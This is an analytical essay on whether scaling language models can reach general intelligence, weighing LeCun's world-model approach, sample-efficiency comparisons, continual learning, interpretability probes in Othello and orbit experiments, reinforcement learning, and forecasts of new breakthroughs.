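The team also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to the same robot data. Cosmos took about four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. This fits LeCun's claim that predicting pixels wastes computation. However, Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so a more experienced team might have got better results from it.

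Scaling also helped V-JEPA 2. More data, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution raised its average score on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. So LeCun's proposal, which is still deep learning, would probably still need big computers. If it led to AGI, scaling language models would not have been enough, but scaling a different kind of model would have been part of the answer.

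### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. At the time it had no product and no research result in its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes LeCun's June comment on the company's planned applications in industry, robotics and health care: "It's not going to happen next year." In September Michael Rabbat, the vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

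The public evidence therefore comes mostly from papers that LeCun has written with academics and former colleagues. In December 2025 he and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that handles images and language. It roughly matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability.

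A November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun deals with a weakness of earlier JEPAs, which predict an average of the possible outcomes. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives their example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To work out where it would have landed had it steered right, the method adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right. This works over short steps because making a step ten times shorter makes the separate effects of steering and current ten times smaller, but their interaction a hundred times smaller. The method would become unreliable over a long journey.

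LeCun's approach has produced good research on video and robots, but nothing close to a general system. It hasn't yet been tried at the scale of the leading language models, so its modest results are weak evidence against it.

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun often supports his case by comparing the amount of visual data a young child receives with the amount of text a language model trains on. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported this calculation again on 30 November 2026. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each.

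- Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes
- Language model: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

LeCun allows for up to 30 trillion tokens, or 90 terabytes, and calls both totals about 100 terabytes. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. In 2023 LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, ten times his current figure. On that basis, he calculated that even a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as a language model, according to Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*. Some models may now train on 100 trillion tokens, which would be 300 terabytes, well over twice the total for the child in his current estimate.

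A bigger problem is that bytes measure storage, not how much there is to learn. An uncompressed 4K camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 750 megabytes a second. Even pointed at a wall, it would produce more data in 43 hours than the four-year-old has taken in.

LeCun answers that the redundancy of video is an advantage. If one part of a scene can be predicted from another, a learner can discover the regularity that connects them. The argument is reasonable, but it is about the structure of the data, and the number of terabytes does little to support it.

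V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake, yet it can't clear a table. A shortage of visual data therefore can't be the whole explanation. A child also chooses where to look, picks things up and drops them, which a model can't do by watching internet video. LeCun himself notes that babies of about eight months repeatedly throw toys from their high chairs and watch them fall.

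People born blind are another problem for the argument from vision. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay and video from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, points out that they are just as intelligent as sighted people despite receiving far less sensory data. But they still have touch, movement and contact with other people, so their intelligence doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

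### How much experience a learner needs

The byte count is also hard to reconcile with another of LeCun's complaints, that people learn from far less data than machines do. If vision counts, a small child may have received as much data as a language model. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) argued that a three-year-old would need to take in only 474 kilobits a second to match the training data of Llama, Meta's language model. That is 3% of the rate LeCun assumes. The child looks far more efficient if only words count. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, using a deliberately high estimate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

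Games and driving allow cleaner comparisons. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top rank at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) puts AlphaStar's training at the equivalent of 200 years of human play, while *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, puts it at 60,000. The figures probably differ because DeepMind trained many versions against each other and the smaller figure covers only one. Transformer reports that Waymo's driverless cars have driven more than 200 million miles, while its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida.

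The table assumes that a professional StarCraft player has practised for 10,000 hours, that a Waymo averages 30 miles an hour, and that a 16-year-old has been awake for 16 hours a day.

| What is compared | Machine | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age four | 20 trillion tokens | 105 million words | 190,000 |
| Data by age four, with vision | 60 terabytes | 115 terabytes | 0.5 |
| StarCraft, one version of AlphaStar | 200 years | 1.1 years | 175 |
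| StarCraft, the larger count | 60,000 years | 1.1 years | 53,000 |
| Driving, lessons only | 6.7 million hours | 50 hours | 130,000 |
| Driving, all waking life to 16 | 6.7 million hours | 93,000 hours | 71 |

People are ahead in every row but one, by factors ranging from 71 to 190,000. Waymo's figure overstates how much driving its cars needed in order to learn, since most of those miles came from carrying passengers, but it also leaves out billions of simulated miles.

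Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the first, but to an even greater degree. This would explain why they can do very well on tests and then make basic mistakes at work. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", and thinks a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. He declined to describe the method he is working on.

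The way companies teach models new skills fits his diagnosis. *The sample efficiency black hole* reports that each skill, even polishing a Word document, takes the work of hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may try it hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

Defenders of scaling have three main replies:

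A child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so a fair comparison between a child and a model would include them. But evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in the human genome, which is too small. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes at two bits each, while a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits each, over 13,000 times as much. Evolution may instead have supplied good learning rules and drives, which could be worth a great deal of data. It still doesn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining needs so many examples of each new skill.

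Bigger models need less data, but the scaling law limits how much less. In the corrected formula for Chinchilla, the finite size of the network adds 0.0815 to the error and the finite data adds 0.0752. An infinitely large network would remove the first amount, so it could reach the same error with so little data that the data term rose to 0.1567. That cuts the data by a factor of (0.1567/0.0752)^(1/0.3658), or about 7.4, from 1.4 trillion tokens to 188 billion. A person encounters perhaps 200 million words by adulthood, so the infinite network would still need over 900 times as many. However, the formula describes only one design and training method, and a better method could have a different curve.

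**Inefficiency may not matter.** In a December 2025 debate with LeCun, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown pointed out that AlphaGo learned slowly and still beat every human, according to 林 in *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*. A developer can train a model once and run it billions of times, so training can be worthwhile even if no person would live long enough to finish it.

Brown's reply is the best of the three for common tasks with plenty of data, such as programming. It is much less convincing where data is scarce or private, as in psychotherapy, or where the task keeps changing. A new employee can learn a company's odd procedures in a week, but there may be no way to collect a thousand times that much experience to train a model.

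### A method the brain may use

If evolution supplied a way of learning and very little knowledge, the obvious next step is to look for that way of learning. Byrnes argues that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out more or less random and uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. Humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. He infers that a fairly simple and very powerful algorithm exists, and that language models don't use it.

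Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly takes them to about the level of existing human knowledge but offers no clear way beyond it. If someone wanted an AI to run a restaurant, he expects supporters of language models would propose collecting the emails and files of many successful restaurateurs, or building a simulated restaurant to train in. A person would just open a restaurant and work it out. He guesses that a brain-like system might need no more than one consumer gaming chip, even for training.

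Scott Alexander used nearly the same facts about the brain to argue for scaling. The facts are consistent with both conclusions because they show that a general learning method exists but not how close current methods are to it. One objection to Byrnes is that the cortex may work much like a language model, building a large predictive model from experience, in which case the missing part could be a modest addition. Another is that researchers have tried several alternatives to the transformer and found that they perform only about as well. That could mean that a new design would not bring a large improvement, or that all these designs share a flaw, since researchers train them in much the same way.

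Byrnes's claim about imitation is also somewhat weaker now than when he made it. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its human examples when a computer can check the answer, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that it can take a model far beyond them. His argument is stronger for tasks like running a restaurant, where it can take months to find out whether a decision was good.

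### Learning from one's own experience

Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often cite, but he thinks language models depend too much on human knowledge. He argues that they learn to predict what a person would say next but don't learn what happens when they act. In his view, predicting text isn't a real goal because it changes nothing in the world, and a system without a goal has no way to tell whether it acted well. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in 2025 that machines should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience.

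Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) share the concern in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They cite Silver and Sutton's point that a system that never interacts with its environment can't learn anything beyond what people already know. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and found moves that surprised the best players.

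Go is unusually easy to learn by action, because the rules always determine who won. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that learning by action often takes huge numbers of attempts and needs a well-defined reward, which real life rarely provides. Learning by observation is quicker, but it makes it hard to tell causes from correlations. Children combine the two. Babies learn to tell human faces apart by looking at them, and learn to walk by trying and falling. The paper proposes a system with both kinds of learning and a controller that switches between them, but this is a research plan, and nobody has built it at scale.

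Supporters of scaling can answer that language models already learn from consequences during reinforcement learning, so Sutton's objection no longer applies to all of training. It still applies after training, when developers freeze the weights.

### Frozen weights and continual learning

When circumstances change, people have to collect new data and retrain a frozen model. Dupoux and colleagues argue that adding more data in advance can't fully solve this, since real life always contains unusual cases and keeps changing.

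Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred people at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that a program that has stopped learning has the advantage over a person in five games on one evening, but would lose it over a hundred games in a month. The essay goes too far elsewhere, claiming that language models had not produced one correct new idea in any field, which is no longer true, and putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

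A frozen model can still learn temporarily from its input. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Some models now accept a million tokens of input, roughly what a worker who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour would take in over about 12 working weeks.

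A harness can extend this by saving notes for the model to read later. Notes work well for facts, such as which customer wants invoices on paper, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words. A model that has to reread its notes on everything it has done will also eventually run out of room or miss the note that matters.

The direct solution is continual learning, in which the weights keep changing after deployment. The main obstacle is that new learning tends to destroy old learning. For example, a unit with two inputs and weights of 1 and 0 has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1. If it is then trained to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0, the first weight falls to 0, but the second doesn't change because its input is 0. The unit now gets the new case right but wrongly outputs 0 for the old one. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both right, but training on the new case alone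 can't produce them. Developers normally avoid this problem by mixing old and new examples, which takes a lot of compute when a model has trained on trillions of tokens.

Researchers have made some progress. In 2025 a team at MIT led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write study notes on a passage and then update its weights using them. The model answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

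Later that year, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried changing only the small part of a model's memory that a new fact used most. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights as usual. This is a large improvement, but the model was small, and the test used short factual questions, which are very different from the work an employee gets better at over several years.

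Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He and the supporters of scaling can both be right if frequent retraining, long inputs and better notes turn out to be enough to fill this gap. But scaling alone will have fallen short, however good the frozen models become, if lasting learning on the job requires a new basic method.

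## The reply that undiscovered or hidden knowledge could close the gap

When critics list abilities that models lack, supporters of scaling often reply that whatever is missing may already exist, or that someone may soon find it. They may mean that the knowledge is implicit in the training data, that trained models have abilities they don't show, or that researchers will find new ideas (or have found them and kept them secret). Experiments can test the first two claims, but the third is a forecast, which is much harder to check.

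### What a learner can get from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that text isn't enough. They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the land, but it studies the signals until it can predict how each person will reply, and then it cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, can't learn what the words mean.

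Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to an astronomer. Early astronomers couldn't touch the planets, so they guessed at the mechanism by watching lights move across the sky. For centuries they guessed wrong, adding more and more circles to make an Earth-centred model fit. Copernicus's first models fitted the data less well than the best Earth-centred ones, so accuracy alone would have favoured the wrong theory. Astronomers also needed Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. An octopus with the same preference could look for the simplest world that would produce such messages. It can feel the tides, so it might work out which words refer to them and build up from there. Numbers such as π might help in the same way.

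The comparison makes the octopus's task look a little easier than it is, because astronomers could see the planets, while the octopus gets only messages about bears. Guerzhoy's stronger point is that Bender and Koller had predicted that a model trained only on text couldn't learn arithmetic, and small transformers have since learned to add whole numbers. He claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus must fail, not that it would succeed.

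### The Othello experiments

Researchers can more easily find out what a network has learned about a world if that world is very simple, so several teams have used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour each disc is now.

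In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the team trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

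The team then trained a probe, a small second network, to read the board from the first network's activations, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers. The best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the first network was untrained. Next, the team altered the activations until the probe reported a change to one square. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should have changed to moves legal on the edited board, and they did. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

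At first only a non-linear probe worked well. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Neel Nanda and colleagues solved this in 2023 by using linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Suppose a disc counts as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn counts as +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour is the product of these two numbers, and no weighted sum of them can separate black from white in all four cases. The network doesn't need to compute this product, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

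The finding has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two games with different rules. The networks mostly used the same representation of the board for both games, and a probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar internal board in a network trained on step-by-step solutions to a puzzle. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes could also identify which of Othello's rules an illegal move broke.

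These results depend heavily on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work showing that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it then produces mostly invalid games. Human writing resembles championship games more than random ones, since people write about what interests them and leave out most of what could happen, but there is far more human writing than there was championship data.

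### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A network can also predict its data almost perfectly and still miss the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The transformer's outputs implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

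Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a model further to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a board with some errors can be good enough for predicting legal moves. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the edits show that training gave the network a board it uses, but not that the finished network could discover new rules.

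Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to how the data was encoded. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that giving each token a longer list of numbers barely helped, while using fewer bins helped a great deal.

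They then gave a transformer ordinary coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. It learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newton's forces instead. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

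The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict well, whereas one given a long history can just continue the ellipse.

Newton's law was therefore implicit in the data, but the original network didn't find it after training on 20 billion tokens. The changes that worked were fairly simple and general, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get more out of existing data. But people made those changes, and they already knew which law they were looking for.

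### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Some knowledge is stored in a trained model but doesn't appear in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured a model's knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct one ranked higher. They compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a linear probe that read its activations.

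One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 was most likely to answer "BMW". The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. When prompted to judge whether each answer was true, it ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although Gemma hadn't produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

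Averaged over the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| The probe's favourite among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
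| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The models clearly encode facts that they don't state. But even when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe chose wrongly on about two-thirds of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models because of the cost, so the gap could be different in those models. Better retrieval would make models more reliable, but it wouldn't give them a skill they had never learned.

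### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Hidden skills would matter more than hidden facts. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' reasoning, but perhaps mainly by making them use methods they already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

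With one attempt, the models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Before | After |
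|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on each attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on each attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved in 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average share solved in 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model much better at A and stopped it from trying whatever had occasionally worked on B.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the retrained model to 23 of its 25. They also found that, unlike the retraining, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, added new methods.

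Their conclusion covers the training methods of early 2025, and they suggested that more training and longer interaction with an environment might change it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

The distinction between adding ability and drawing it out also becomes less useful on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, so no practical test would show that it could. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. In practice it has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

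The major mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 make it hard to believe that reinforcement learning only saves a few hundred attempts, though searching through written reasoning explains some of that success. Changing the harness can also raise scores on puzzles without changing the weights, so a low score doesn't always show what a model could do. None of this solves the problem of lasting learning on the job.

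### Ideas that nobody has published

If the missing piece isn't in the data or in today's models, someone still has to invent it. Arguments about this easily turn into speculation. For example, a sceptic points to the limits of current chips, and someone asks what would happen if cheap quantum computers became available. For this reason, some sceptics refuse to argue about hardware.

Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten, of a 25% chance within three years of an idea as important as the transformer, is at least specific enough to examine. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If a method has gone a years without an equally important successor, the chance that it will go at least t more is

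a/(a + t).

The formula follows if the present is a random moment in the total wait, T. The fraction of the wait that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At least t years remain if that fraction is at most a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of no successor in the next nine years is 9/18, or 50%, and the chance of none in the next three is 9/12, or 75%.

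The answer depends heavily on which past idea the missing one has to match. Alexander's post lists several landmarks, and the formula gives a very different forecast for each:

| Most recent idea of similar importance | Age in 2026 | Median further wait | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 59 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16 years | 16% |
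| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Written-out reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 2 years | 60% |

The choice of formula matters less. If breakthroughs arrived at a constant average rate with a median wait of nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 21% instead of 25%.

Lindy's law also leaves out everything else we know about the field. Alexander thinks it is too cautious, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI can increasingly help them. He accepts that the easiest ideas may already have been found, but says growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this. That may be true, but his list of landmarks is too short to show it.

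A more serious problem is that the next big idea might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of the ideas as important as the transformer would close the gap, the 25% falls to 12.5%, and it falls further if AGI needs two of them. A new idea may also take time to produce results. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and a new method could use the huge computers that already exist.

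He also expects that if scaling stalled, laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. They surely have some, and Sutskever is already working on a method he won't describe. But untested proposals are plentiful, and most probably don't work. A secret method that worked far better than the public ones would be hard to hide for long, because a company would want to sell products based on it. Secrecy is therefore more likely to make forecasts wrong by a few months than by many years.

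### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

AI might speed up the search. Companies already use it for much of their research and programming, but the evidence on how much this speeds up progress is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computation and organisational investment.

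The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. If each further gain takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace. The report is better evidence about speed because it includes measurements.

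Writing code faster also speeds up only the coding part of research. Experiments still have to run, and someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time in a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project would then take 64 days, so research as a whole would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

AI can sometimes do that part as well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This counts against the view that today's systems can't come up with useful new methods. But the agents worked on failures that could be measured,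 and models are still poor at judging research proposals whose success can't be measured that way.

Some of the missing abilities can be measured. For example, researchers can measure how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so AI agents could test thousands of new learning methods on small models. But a method that works well on a small model may fail on a large one, and each large test is expensive. Even if the search succeeded, scaling would have been enough only indirectly, because the scaled-up systems would have had to invent a new basic method.

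### When an unknown discovery counts in a forecast

Critics can fairly object that nobody can refute an appeal to unknown discoveries. If scaling stalls and no new idea appears by 2030, a believer can say that one will arrive by 2035. The same objection applies to a sceptic who insists that something essential will always be missing, whatever machines learn to do.

An unknown discovery deserves more weight when there is good reason to think it exists. The orbit data contained Newton's law before anyone trained a transformer to find it. Similarly, people learn lasting skills from very little experience, so some physical process can do it. The case for cheap quantum computers is much weaker, because nobody has shown they would help with either problem.

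It also helps if the forecast has a date and can turn out to be wrong. Alexander's estimate meets this standard reasonably well, if people agree in advance on what would count as being as important as the transformer. If nothing qualifies by 2029, the transformer will have gone 12 years without a successor, and the estimated chance of one in the following three years will fall from 25% to 20%.

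## Evidence on whether trained models reason or match patterns

What trained models can already do determines how much a future discovery would have to add. Some critics think these models only match patterns, producing whatever usually followed similar text in training. If so, they should often fail when a familiar problem is changed slightly so that it looks the same but has a different solution, and they should be unable to find new results. If training has instead produced general methods of reasoning, a model should still solve a problem when its names and numbers change, and it should sometimes discover things that nobody knew.

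Both predictions allow exceptions. People who reason well still make slips, and a pattern-matcher with enough attempts might find something new by chance. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires knowing what kind of change makes a model fail, and how much of a discovery came from the people and software around it.

### Altered and enlarged problems

Researchers at Apple published the two best-known tests of the first prediction. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* turned school mathematics questions into templates, so that a computer could swap the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. Models did somewhat worse on the altered questions, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as that some of the fruit being counted was smaller than average.

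This counts against the view that those models had fully learned the method. But school questions rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also assume that any number given should be used. The models are also old by now.

In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty can be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew.

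Critics found two faults in the design. Some of the larger puzzles required more text than the models could output. At ten tokens a move, the 15-disc puzzle takes about 330,000 tokens. The larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, because the rules make it impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three. Marking a model wrong on those versions doesn't measure its reasoning.

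The limit on output can't excuse failures at ten discs, which take only about 10,000 tokens. But a collapse doesn't show that the model lacked the method either. Suppose that it knows the method and gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake:

| Discs | Moves | Whole solution right, at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
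| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from good with five discs to almost zero with ten, even though it is no worse at choosing each move. A person who had to dictate the 1,023 moves for ten discs without looking at the pegs would probably fail too. To tell whether a model made occasional slips or lacked a method, researchers would have to look at where its first errors occur and whether it recovers when it can check its work.

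### Scoring abduction separately

Larson's claim is more specific than the general charge of pattern matching, because he expects models that learn by induction to lack abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* found that models such as GPT and Llama generally did worse on abduction than on deduction, which fits his view. However, the paper also cites an argument that people, too, find deduction more natural when they reason from effects back to causes, so the gap may not be unique to machines.

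*Wiring the 'Why'* compares deduction, induction and abduction by pooling scores from other studies, but differences in test difficulty can reverse their ranking. Scores on abduction may also depend on what a model knows. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) points out that questions about everyday events test common knowledge as well as reasoning. A model that doesn't know that cold weather can burst pipes won't suggest a burst pipe as an explanation, however well it reasons. The paper's own test of induction and abduction therefore puts every necessary fact in the prompt.

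The broadest recent test covers abduction alone. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, gave eight language models 50 cases from each of 27 datasets, in fields from medicine to cybersecurity. The eight include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none of the strongest current models. On ART, a set of everyday stories, a model either picks the better of two explanations or writes its own:

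| Model | Picks the right explanation | Writes an explanation judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 92.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0% | 26.7% |

Guessing would get half of the first column right. Correcting for guessing lowers Qwen's score there to about 84%, which is still far above its score for writing explanations. Jev, a decision system that isn't a language model, picked the right explanation 86.7% of the time, so picking an explanation doesn't seem to require much. Larson's argument is mostly about coming up with the explanation, which is also what most scholars think Peirce meant by abduction.

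The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because another language model marked each written explanation against a single reference answer. For example, if a man comes home to an open front door and the reference answer is that a burglar broke in, a model that suggests his son forgot to close it may be marked wrong, even though that is also a good explanation.

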